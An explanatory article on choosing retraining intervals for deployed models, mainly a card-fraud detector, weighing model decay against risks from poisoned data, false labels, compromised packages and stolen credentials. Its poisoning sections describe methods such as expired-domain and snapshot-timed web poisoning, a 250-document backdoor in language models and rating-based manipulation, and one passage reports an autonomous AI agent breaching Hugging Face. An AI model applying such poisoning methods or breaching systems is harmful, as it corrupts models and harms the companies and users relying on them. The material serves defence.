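# How often to retrain a deployed model: keeping up with drift without letting in poisoned data or unvetted changes

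## What retraining involves and why its frequency matters

Retraining means fitting a deployed machine-learning model again on data that includes newer examples. Engineers do it because the patterns a model learned can become outdated as prices and the behavior of customers and criminals change. They may train the new version from scratch or start from the current one. A release replaces the current version with the new one, and the retraining interval is the time between scheduled retrainings.

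*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of how often to retrain as a sum of two costs, the errors of an ageing model and the expense of replacing it. The expense covers computing and the staff who clean the data and deploy the model. The paper adds that a new model generally brings a higher risk. That risk is harder to estimate than the expense of computing, partly because some of it depends on people who want the model to fail.

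A fraud detector shows both sides. Suppose a company handles a million card payments a day for online shops. The company and its figures are invented, but the figures are close to real ones. *How we built it*, Stripe's account of its fraud system Radar, puts fraud at roughly one payment in 1,000, so the invented company would face about 1,000 fraudulent payments a day. Radar weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment and decides in under 100 milliseconds. The invented detector works in a similar way. It gives each payment a score from 0 to 100, and the company blocks every payment that scores above 95.

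### One retraining cycle

The cycle starts with collecting data. Each payment leaves a record of the amount, the time, the shop, the device, the delivery address and the card's recent activity. The company trains only on records from the last 90 days, its training window.

Training also needs labels that mark each payment as fraudulent or genuine, and these arrive late and unevenly. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com (2021), describes two sources. Investigators settle a case in minutes to days, while notices from outside, such as those from card issuers, take days to weeks. Nobody sends a notice that a payment was genuine, so most genuine payments get their label only after a fixed period has passed, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) points out. The newest records are therefore the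 worst labelled, and a company that retrains every night either leaves them out or trains on a lopsided sample.

Blocked payments are even worse, because the company never learns whether it was right to block them. According to the abstract of a talk on Stripe's system, published by PyData, a team that trains only on payments with known outcomes ends up with too little fraud in its data, and its new models "forget" how to detect the kinds that the old ones stopped. Tax and colleagues mention the usual remedy of approving a certain percentage of payments regardless of their score. This gives unbiased labels but deliberately lets some fraud through.

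Training itself may be the quickest step. Stripe cut its training time by more than 85 percent, to under two hours, by removing one component of its model, and Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce firms can afford the computing for daily retraining. Stripe announced in a press release for an earlier version of Radar, carried in Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0*, that it would train and evaluate new models daily. A firm that trains models daily can still release them less often, so it is worth considering training frequency and release frequency separately.

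The company then tests the candidate against the old model on recent labelled payments kept out of training, counting the frauds each one catches and the genuine payments each one blocks. If the candidate passes, the company releases it and monitors it, first through its scores, which are available at once, and later through the labels.

All this takes time, and the old model keeps making decisions until the new one is released. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated this delay on streams of 10,000 examples, where no new run could start while another was under way. With a run scheduled every 500 steps and a delay of 520 steps between starting a run and releasing its model, every second run was skipped, so only about 10 of the 20 scheduled retrainings took place.

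### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. Staleness is the loss of accuracy as training data ages. Drift is the usual cause of staleness, but some drift does little harm.

Drift can be a change in the inputs alone. For example, the company signs up several airlines, so the average payment grows and more cards come from abroad. The mix of payments has changed, but a payment with any given set of characteristics is as likely to be fraudulent as before. In the usual notation, where X is the inputs and y is the correct answer, P(X) has changed while P(y | X) has stayed the same.

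The relation between inputs and labels, P(y | X), can also change. Suppose runs of one-dollar payments to a charity used to come from donors. Then thieves start making small donations to find out which stolen card numbers still work, a practice known as card testing, and most such runs are now fraudulent. A model trained before the change will still classify them as legitimate. Stripe reports a shift of this sort over almost seven years, from mainly stolen-card fraud to a growing share of rapid card testing.

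Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call the first kind virtual drift and the second real drift. When Dasari screened a public set of 590,000 card transactions, 190 of its 428 input features had shifted between the first half and the second, yet accuracy either did not fall or fell inconsistently. An alarm based only on the inputs would have triggered a retraining of doubtful value. Such an alarm can also miss real drift because, as Tax and colleagues explain, until the labels arrive, nobody can detect a change in P(y | X) unless the inputs change too. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, describe two cases that a fraud team would have to tell apart before it has labels: a popular item on sale, which makes the detector block too many good customers, and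 a real attack, which makes it miss fraud.

Fraudsters deliberately cause much of this drift by varying a failed method until it works. The company can also cause drift by accident. For example, if it improves its login check, fewer known fraudsters reach the payment page, so the payment model scores a different mix of users from the one in its training data.

### Periodic, triggered and incremental updating

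Periodic retraining runs on a fixed schedule, regardless of the data. Triggered retraining starts when a measured quantity crosses a limit set by a rule called the trigger. One common trigger is based on the error rate over a recent stretch of predictions. Another uses a drift detector, a statistical test that compares an older stretch of the data stream with a newer one. Korycki and Krawczyk describe detectors with two levels of signal. At the first level, the system starts storing recent examples and training a replacement model in the background. At the second, the replacement takes over.

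A trigger based on errors needs labels, and a fraud team gets them late. Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express note in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) that much drift research assumes labels arrive immediately after each prediction. A trigger that performs well in such a study could fire weeks late at the payment company.

Incremental updating adjusts the deployed model after each new example or small batch, without separate training runs. In Dasari's experiments, adding scheduled retraining to incremental updates changed average accuracy after the drift by no more than 1.3 percentage points on each of three datasets, whatever the schedule. But the model was a simple linear one, every label arrived immediately and nobody was attacking it. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) describes a more complicated system at the fraud-scoring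 firm Sift, where models already adjusted themselves in real time but the firm still had to retrain often to capture the structure of new fraud patterns. Incremental updating also removes the natural point for testing, because there is never a finished candidate to approve before deployment.

### Poisoning

Anyone who can make a payment can add a record to the company's training data. *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic, makes the general point that the training population becomes part of the attack surface. An attacker can exploit this by poisoning the data, which means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants.

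The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack makes the model worse in general. For example, an attacker might feed the payment company so many misleading records that its detector blocks many good customers and the company has to switch it off. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only for a small set of cases, such as payments to one shop that the attacker controls. A backdoor changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a pattern the attacker has chosen, such as an odd combination of amount and delivery address. The company can detect general damage by monitoring ordinary accuracy figures, but a targeted attack or a backdoor may not change those figures.

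Some poisoning relies on wrong labels. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that its model takes in feedback when merchants mark payments as fraudulent. In any system that takes such feedback, a dishonest merchant could try to report good payments as bad. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies examples that the victim then labels correctly. For example, a fraud ring could open accounts with its own cards and spend several weeks buying gift cards at night, in amounts just under 50 dollars, paying for every one. The company correctly labels these payments as genuine. The next model gives that pattern a low fraud score, and the ring then repeats it with stolen cards. An audit of the labels would find no errors. However, NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically take more poisoned examples than those with false labels.

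It is hard to say how often poisoning happens. NIST considers it difficult to mount in the real world, because the attacker needs some control over training, and lists only a few documented cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter, lasted less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to shift Gmail's spam filter. On the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, someone submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware, and the service came to misclassify it. These incidents bear directly on how often to retrain, because in each the attackers prepared their examples after the first release and counted on the model being continuously updated. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of automated pipelines that keep learning from network traffic, describes their security against poisoning as sparsely studied.

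A retraining trigger can give an attacker another way to interfere. Korycki and Krawczyk argue that false data can imitate drift, which either forces a needless adaptation or slows adaptation to a real change. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) examines a malware classifier whose owner adds to the next training set the new files that a drift detector ranks as most unusual. An attacker who can make a file look unusual enough to be selected therefore has some influence over what the classifier learns next, although a human analyst may inspect the selected files first.

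### What a shorter interval changes

If a model is retrained every D days, and training, testing and release together take L days, a label that arrives at a random time waits an average of D/2 days for the next run to start and another L days for the release. It therefore begins to affect decisions after D/2 + L days on average and D + L days at most. A shorter interval reduces this wait for an honest record of a new fraud method, but also for a poisoned record and for a repair, such as the removal of poisoned records the company has discovered.

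Frequent retraining also gives an attacker more chances to adjust. The ring that buys gift cards can submit the same number of payments in a year under any schedule, but it can use a few of them after each release to see which ones pass. Monthly releases allow 12 of these tests a year and daily releases allow 365, and after each one the ring can correct its method or push the model a little further. The company also has less time to examine each model. If full labels take three weeks to arrive, a weekly schedule replaces every model before anyone can know how it performed.

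Some risks, though not all, grow with the number of releases because they arise each time a model enters service. Dadok describes one that needs no attacker. A new model can be more accurate overall and still distribute its scores differently, so a customer's old cut-off flags a different share of payments. If the share of traffic sent to review rises from 20 to 21 percent, analysts have 5 percent more work, but a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent triples their work on the day of the launch.

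A per-day risk builds up with calendar time, regardless of how many releases there are. New fraud methods are an example. If thieves invent two a year, the company will face two a year whether it retrains daily or never. Its retraining schedule affects only how long each method keeps working.

The table applies this to the payment company, with L set to one day and an invented 1 percent chance that each release disrupts operations.

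| Interval | Releases a year | Average wait before a labelled payment affects decisions | Chance of at least one disruptive release in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 16 days | 11% |
| 7 days | 52 | 4.5 days | 41% |
| 1 day | 365 | 1.5 days | 97% |

The last column assumes that every release carries the same independent risk, which is probably wrong. A model trained one day after its predecessor shares nearly all its data and should usually behave much like it, which would lower the risk of each daily release. But cutting testing from a week to an afternoon would raise that risk.

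## Measuring how fast a model goes out of date

Whether retraining more often is worth the trouble depends on how much accuracy the model loses each day. A company can estimate this from its own records with a back-test, in which it trains a model on data from before a past date and tests it on data from after that date.

### Back-testing a frozen model

Suppose the payment company picks 1 January of last year as a starting date. It trains a model on the 90 days before that date, freezes it and scores it on the payments of each later day. For each day, it adds up what the model's mistakes would have cost in missed fraud and in good customers turned away. It then trains a fresh model on data up to that day, scores it on the same payments and subtracts the fresh model's loss from the frozen model's. The difference is the loss due to age. The company repeats this from several starting dates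 and plots the average difference against the model's age to get a decay curve.

In symbols, let ℓ(i, j) be the loss on day j of a model whose training data end as day i begins. The extra loss at age a is the average, over all starting dates i, of

ℓ(i, i + a) − ℓ(i + a, i + a).

Regol and colleagues arrange such losses in a table with one row per model and one column per period. They note that teams typically have at most 10 to 20 past models and datasets, so the curve usually has few points.

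Subtracting the fresh model's errors from the frozen model's corrects for days that are hard for any model. If Christmas shopping makes genuine payments look odd, both models make more errors in December, and retraining would not help. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) make a similar correction. They test the old model on today's queries twice, once against current data and once against the data it learned from, and count only the increase in errors. They also count errors only where customers ask for predictions. For example, an estate agency loses little when its model is wrong about studio flats if its customers ask about mansions.

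Forecasters use a related procedure called rolling-origin evaluation, in which the starting date moves forward in steps. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (Zanotti, 2025) applied it over a full year so that the result would not depend on a single season.

The table gives invented results for the payment company, as extra losses per day compared with a fresh model.

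| Model frozen on | At 7 days of age | At 30 days of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | $900 | $4,300 |
| 1 April | $1,100 | $4,700 |
| 1 July | $2,200 | $9,000 |
| Average | $1,400 | $6,000 |

The average daily loss rises in a straight line, by $200 for each day of the model's age, reaching $1,400 at 7 days and $6,000 at 30. A 10-day-old model therefore costs the company $2,000 a day more than a fresh one. The July model's daily loss rose faster, by about $300 per day of age, perhaps because a new fraud method appeared soon after the freeze. A company that worries about bad months should look at the July row as well as the average.

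Single days are noisy, so it's better to average several days around each age, as well as several starting dates. If a fraud costs $100 on average and missed fraud accounts for all of the extra loss, $1,400 is 14 more missed frauds among about 1,000 a day. The old model might miss 40 frauds that the fresh one catches and catch 26 that the fresh one misses. The difference of 14 would then vary by about 8 from day to day by chance alone (the square root of 40 + 26).

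Even a careful back-test probably understates the harm from waiting to retrain when opponents adapt to the model. The records contain only the fraud that thieves tried against the models in use at the time. If the company had kept its January model until March, thieves would have had two months to find its gaps and would have sent more payments through them. The records also lack outcomes for blocked payments, so the company can score the models only on payments that went through.

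### Why randomly mixed test data hides the decay

A common way to test a model is to shuffle all the records and hold some back, but the test set then contains near copies of the training examples. Suppose thieves ran a card-testing wave of 500 payments on 3 March. A random split with 80 percent for training puts about 400 of them in the training set and 100 in the test set, where the model easily detects them. On 3 March, the deployed model would have had to detect the wave without having trained on any of it.

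In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on two published Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. In the time-ordered test, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the following two years. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of malware a detector catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

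| Detector | Malware share in training and test data | F1, randomly mixed | F1, in time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| DREBIN | 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.97 | 0.96 |

About 10 percent of Android apps are malware, by the paper's estimate, so the first two rows are the realistic ones. Drift may not explain the whole gap in those rows, because the detectors also had roughly twice as many apps to train on in the random split.

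In the last two rows, the decay almost disappears because the test data contains so little harmless software. A detector that called every app malware would score 0.95 in those rows. Fraud teams can make the same mistake if they thin out the genuine payments to speed up training and forget to restore the true share of fraud, about one payment in 1,000, in the test data.

Pendlebury and colleagues also require both classes to come from the same period. If a company took its fraud examples from last year and its genuine payments from this month, a model could score well by learning which payments are recent. For example, it might treat a new version of the checkout page as a sign that a payment is genuine.

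TESSERACT scores a malware detector separately for each month, because a running total smooths out a sudden fall, and then averages the monthly scores. The average is useful for ranking detectors but too coarse for choosing a retraining schedule, since a steady 0.6 and a steady fall from 0.9 to 0.3 have the same average. In its tests, DREBIN beat a deep-learning detector for the first few months but averaged 0.58 over two years, compared with 0.64 for the deep-learning detector. A team that retrains often might reasonably choose DREBIN, while one that can't retrain might choose the deep-learning detector.

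### Decay in malware detection

Android malware has unusually long public records. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a detector on one year of apps, and its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 after six months. Over their seven-year dataset, a detector they never updated missed an average of 38 percent of malware. With monthly retraining on 200 newly labelled apps, the best earlier method missed 14 percent and their own missed 9 percent. On newer apps, from 2019 to 2021, both methods missed far more with the same monthly retraining, about 40 percent for the best earlier one and 28 percent for theirs.

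Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed the decay for longer in *LAMDA*, using just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several standard models on apps from 2013 and 2014. One of them, the decision-tree method LightGBM, had an F1 score of 0.97 on held-out months of those two years, 0.59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 0.47 on apps from 2018 to 2025. The share of malware it missed rose from under 2 percent to 51 and then 64 percent, while false alarms did not increase. Because almost all the new errors are missed malware, complaints about blocked software give little warning that a detector of this kind is ageing.

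The scores also declined unevenly. They dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat from 2019 to 2022 and dropped again from 2023 to 2024, so a straight line like the payment company's would fit them poorly. When the same team ran a similar test on an older dataset covering 2012 to 2018, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 and then stayed at about that level. The two datasets contain different shares of malware, which affects F1, but the curves still have different shapes even though both tests are in the same field.

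How fast a model seems to go out of date may also depend on the measure used. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), a successor to that benchmark, tested detectors on 858,859 apps. With features taken from the apps' code and manifest files, LightGBM's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.40 and then 0.36 as the gap between training and test data grew. The chance that it ranked a random malicious app above a random harmless one fell much less, from 98 percent to 82 and then 84 percent. Part of the drop in F1 may therefore come from a cut-off that no longer suits the scores, which a team could adjust without retraining.

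*Moirae* (2026) reports a comparable fall for an existing detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, from 92 percent accuracy in 2017 to 61.5 percent in 2021. The developers of a rival system ran the test. Their AI agents, which judge apps without training on labelled samples, stayed between about 87 and 92 percent. The agents' result needs some caution, because any general-purpose model built after 2021 may have been trained on descriptions of the malware in the test.

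Retraining recovers much of the loss, but not all of it. When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained every month on all new apps, DREBIN's two-year average rose from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68. Both averages were still below the scores on randomly mixed data. The extended version of their paper, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), which covers 400 experiments, found that retraining only after a drift alarm was far more accurate than never retraining and slightly less accurate than retraining at regular intervals.

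Most of these results describe gaps of a year or more. They show that decay can be severe, but give little evidence about how a seven-day-old model differs from a 30-day-old one. The benchmarks of Haque, Kamol and their colleagues also leave out apps on which antivirus programs disagreed, which are probably harder to classify.

### Decay in retail forecasting

Retail forecasts can age much more slowly. Zanotti compared retraining schedules, from weekly to never during the test year, for ten forecasting methods on two datasets. One had 28,298 series of daily sales at Walmart, and the other had 15,053 series of weekly sales by online sellers. On the Walmart data, the forecast error of all but one method stayed nearly the same, rising less than 5 percent even with no retraining for a full year. On the weekly data, less frequent retraining improved the forecasts.

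Retailers also need to know the likely range of sales so they can hold enough spare stock. These range forecasts worsened more as the models aged, but by no more than 5 to 6 percent. For the Walmart data, Zanotti found no significant harm in retraining every month or two instead of every week.

He attributes the result to stable demand in both datasets and cautions that other applications may lack it. The inputs probably help too, because several of the models receive recent sales and rolling averages. These models still react to last week's sales when frozen, and only their learned relation between past and future sales goes out of date. Shoppers also have no reason to make the forecast fail. There is little other evidence for comparison, since *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) describes an earlier study of retail demand as limited to a few models and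 one private dataset.

A fraud team needs to measure how its own model's accuracy changes over time, rather than assume it will decline as a malware detector's does. In Dasari's card data, many features shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy.

### Late labels

The back-test above assumed that the company already knew which payments were fraudulent when it trained the model. In practice, labels can take weeks to arrive, so the most recent payments, which contain the most information about new fraud methods, are also the least verified.

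Suppose 40 percent of frauds are confirmed within a week and nearly all within three weeks (these figures are invented too). If the company trains on last week's payments and treats everything unreported as genuine, it mislabels 60 percent of that week's fraud. This does limited harm for an old fraud method, because earlier weeks supply plenty of correct examples, but a method that first appeared last week has no earlier examples. Even if every payment of that type is fraudulent, only 40 percent will be labeled as fraud in the training data. If the detector's scores match that percentage, it will give such payments about 40 points, far below the 95 at which the company blocks payments.

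The back-test has to reproduce this handicap. When the company trains its January model, it should use only the labels it had on 1 January, because the model could not have learned from bank notices that arrived in February. The company needs final labels for the test days, so it should leave out the most recent three weeks, when missed frauds still look like correct approvals and make the frozen model seem better than it is.

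A cautious company might train only on payments that are at least 21 days old. The next table shows how this changes the gain from faster retraining, assuming the $200 slope and one day for training, testing and release.

| Retraining interval | Average age of newest training data, immediate labels | Extra loss per day | Average age, 21-day wait for labels | Extra loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
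| 30 days | 16 days | $3,200 | 37 days | $7,400 |
| 7 days | 4.5 days | $900 | 25.5 days | $5,100 |
| 1 day | 1.5 days | $300 | 22.5 days | $4,500 |

Going from monthly to daily retraining removes 91 percent of the extra loss when labels arrive immediately, but 39 percent with the wait for labels. It saves $2,900 a day in both cases, but the wait adds $4,200 a day in losses that no retraining schedule can reduce. Going from weekly to daily retraining saves $600 a day, whereas getting the labels a week sooner would save $1,400 a day on any schedule.

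These calculations assume the straight line continues beyond the 30 days the company measured, because a monthly schedule with late labels uses data up to 52 days old. If the curve flattens, retraining more often helps less. In the extreme case where the extra loss stops growing after 21 days, all three schedules produce the same extra loss.

The malware studies mostly avoid this problem by using hindsight. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. Chen and colleagues simulated their human analysts with the same kind of verdicts, so each month's retraining used labels that a real team might not have had until much later. Monthly retraining probably helps less in live use than either paper reports.

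A company can get some labels sooner by having people check selected cases, but there are too many to check them all. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022), in *Learn to Adapt*, estimate that labelling 0.01 percent of a stream of more than a million web samples a day would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. Labelling a few well-chosen cases can still improve a model substantially. When Pendlebury and colleagues labelled the 1 percent of new apps about which DREBIN was least certain, 709 apps over two years, its average score rose from 0.58 to 0.71, more than half of the improvement from labelling all 71,988. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports results comparable to full retraining on both Android and Windows malware, with up to 90 percent lower labelling costs.

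More labels can also help when the schedule stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' tests on apps from 2019 to 2021, one standard detector, retrained monthly, missed 49 percent of malware with 50 new labels a month and 35 percent with 400. Using the model's own predictions in place of analysts' labels is riskier. An earlier system, DroidEvolver, did this to avoid manual labelling, but Chen and colleagues note that later research found its mistakes quickly corrupted its training data.

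## Listing what each retraining run exposes

The faster a model goes out of date, the stronger the case for retraining it often. But every run depends on things that other people can change. At the payment company, these are the payment records, their labels, the training software, the accounts that run the nightly job and the stored files of earlier models. Retraining more often makes some of these more dangerous and has little effect on others.

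### Source data

Anyone with a card can add to the payment company's source data. A company that trains on text or pictures from the web has even less control, since it copies strangers' pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could make sure that chosen material ends up in such a dataset, and timing matters in both.

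One poisoning method uses expired web domains. Many image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of those addresses are on expired domains, and whoever buys one can serve any picture to later downloaders under the original caption. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, in their own copy. The model they trained on it misclassified a chosen image as intended 60 percent of the time.

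The new owner can only affect downloads made after the purchase, so a company that downloads the pictures again for each retraining run takes the risk every time, while one that reuses its first copy takes it only once. The risk also grows as the list ages. Expired domains hosted 0.7 percent of the images in LAION-400M, published in 2021, but 6.5 percent in a list of celebrity faces from 2010. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, logged the requests without serving any false pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

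The other method relies on knowing when someone will collect the data. Wikipedia does not allow automated copying of its live site and instead publishes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably miss the snapshot. However, the snapshot process goes through the articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a particular one. If the attacker edits the article just before that, the false text stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues propose, as one remedy, a hold period, which is a fixed delay before new content can enter the snapshot.

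A company that retrains monthly on the latest snapshot takes in 12 snapshots a year. One that retrains daily takes in 24, because most of its runs reuse a snapshot it already has. Predictable timing matters less for the payment company, because nobody deletes a suspicious payment within minutes, so the record remains no matter when the attacker creates it.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The backdoor made the model useless whenever the attacker's pattern appeared. The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, compared with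 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's. The extra clean text gave no protection, since the attack worked equally well on both.

If the same number were enough at the payment company, an attacker would need 250 payments among the 90 million in the training window, or about three a day. This is only an illustration, because a fraud detector is a very different model and poisoning it might take many more. But if the number of poisoned records matters more than their share, an engineer who lengthens the training window to dilute bad records may collect more of them. Retraining more often does not change how many records the window holds.

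Some companies also buy training data, which gives the supplier's staff, and anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems, a chance to alter it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which provides training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had confirmed a security breach. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The reported harm was theft, and claims that the thieves had obtained customers' datasets were unconfirmed. Still, an intruder who can copy training data may also be able to change it, depending on their access.

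### Labels and user feedback

The investigators, card issuers, merchants and cardholders who supply the payment company's labels can all be wrong, and some have a reason to lie. For example, a cardholder might try to get money back by disputing a purchase they made, which teaches the model that a legitimate payment was fraudulent.

Gmail's spam filter learns from users who report that a message in their spam folder is not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes at least four large attempts by spammers to exploit this between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers reported huge numbers of their own messages as legitimate. These false labels were meant to shift the boundary the filter had learned between spam and legitimate mail. Bursztein does not say how far the boundary moved, if at all. Such an attack needs many accounts, but he also describes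 black markets where accounts are routinely sold.

People can also use feedback to harm others. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its position in app stores. A dishonest merchant could try something similar by reporting a rival's customers as fraudsters.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that an attacker can change a language model's behavior just by rating its answers, though this may give less direct control than writing them would. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an attacker can ask a question in a way that sometimes produces the desired answer, approve that answer and reject the others. When the developer next trains on the ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the attacker's answer, even to people who ask in an ordinary way. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, which persisted when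 the researchers mixed in honest ratings.

A shorter retraining interval brings false reports into the model sooner, which leaves investigators less time to find and correct them. It doesn't change how many false reports attackers can send.

### Software packages

Training jobs rely on packages of ready-made code, often written by people outside the company, and each package may depend on several others. Anyone who controls one of these packages can run code on the machine that trains the model, and that machine usually has access to the training data and to passwords for other systems.

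In December 2022, an attacker targeted the "nightly" version of PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks. The nightly version, which has the latest changes, needed a package called torchtriton that PyTorch kept in its own index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python software, and the installation program gave PyPI priority. PyTorch warned that anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux with the standard installer between 25 and 30 December had received the malicious package. Once a program loaded the package, it copied login keys and other files and sent them to the attacker. The attack did not affect people who used the stable versions.

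A similar attack hit PyTorch Lightning, a package for organising training code, on 30 April 2026. Attackers published two versions that stole credentials. According to Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, the attackers bypassed the project's normal build process, and PyPI blocked the versions within hours. In an advisory reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), the developers told users to replace every exposed credential and rebuild affected systems. They did not mention any altered models, but code that can steal credentials from a training machine could also alter the training data or the finished model there.

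The short duration of these attacks helps show how retraining frequency affects the risk. In the March 2026 attack that reached Mercor, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that the versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which users downloaded them more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimated from the usual download rate that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were automatically fetching the newest version. A related attack on another package, telnyx, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

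Suppose the payment company installs the newest version of every package before each run. If the timing of its runs is unrelated to the attack, the chance that at least one run starts during the attack is the attack's length divided by the retraining interval, up to 100 percent. The table applies this to the two attacks of March 2026 and to the attack on PyTorch's nightly version, which lasted about five days.

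| Attack | Duration | Chance with daily runs | With weekly runs | With runs every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 h 32 min | 11% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| telnyx | 3 h 42 min | 15% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| PyTorch nightly | about 5 days | 100% | 71% | 17% |

Retraining 30 times as often makes a run 30 times as likely to fall within a short attack. If the attack lasts longer than the retraining interval, at least one run is certain to fall within it.

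The company can avoid most of this risk without changing its schedule. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version of each package along with a checksum, a number calculated from the package's contents. The installer rejects any file that does not match, so new code enters the nightly runs only when an engineer updates the list. The company could also refuse package versions less than, say, three days old. That would have blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, but probably not torchtriton in the last two days of that attack. The delay also holds back security fixes, so PyPI advises teams to scan for known vulnerabilities and make exceptions for urgent updates.

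The version behind a label such as "stable" can change. When attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026, they also replaced its container images, which bundle a program with the software it needs. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), for about two and a half hours anyone who requested the image labelled "main-stable" received the malicious version.

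### Automation accounts

A scheduled retraining job runs under an automation account, so no engineer has to log in. The account can read the payment records, install software, save the new model and perhaps put it into service. Anyone who obtains its credentials can do the same. A team that retrains monthly could have an engineer start each run by hand, but one that retrains daily will almost certainly use automation.

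The October attack on LiteLLM shows that a second person's approval may not be enough. The attacker apparently used stolen access tokens, which work like passwords, from three of the company's engineers. The attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process and start a release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records that would have helped investigators. LiteLLM believes all the tokens came from the logs of an internal system that was accessible from the internet. If the payment company requires two people to approve a new model, it should make sure that an intruder can't find both people's credentials in the same place.

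Stolen credentials also let attackers move from one package to the next. LiteLLM was compromised in March after one of its dependencies, the security scanner Trivy, exposed a token that let the attackers publish packages. The malicious versions of LiteLLM then collected their users' credentials, which could give the attackers access to more packages. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as the thefts succeed. A retraining run that installs a bad package can therefore cause harm long after the package is gone.

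In November 2026, attackers went further with two malicious versions of a Microsoft toolkit for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the code looked for stored passwords and tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, though investigators had not confirmed that it obtained any. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argued that a build system that can request new tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords would not be enough. The toolkit is not for training models, but a retraining job with permission to request tokens would have the same weakness.

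A permanent credential is a per-day risk because a thief can use it at any time, even between runs. PyPI recommends that package developers use short-lived tokens for this reason. Suppose the payment company replaced its permanent credential with a token that worked only during each two-hour run (the run time is invented). A valid token would exist for 730 hours a year under a daily schedule and 24 hours under a monthly one, compared with 8,760 hours for a permanent credential. The risk would then depend on the number of runs, but even with daily retraining the token would be valid only about 8 percent of the time.

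### Stored model files

The company has to store the deployed model and will usually keep older versions for rollback. It may also start training from a downloaded model. Engineers, storage administrators and the automation account may all be able to overwrite these files. An attacker with the same access could replace the deployed model directly, without poisoning data or waiting for the next run.

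Malicious source data can give an attacker a way into the systems where models are stored, even before any model trains on it, if the software that processes the data can be made to run code. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) describes a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's data-processing machines, then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets, but its investigation, which was still under way, had found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

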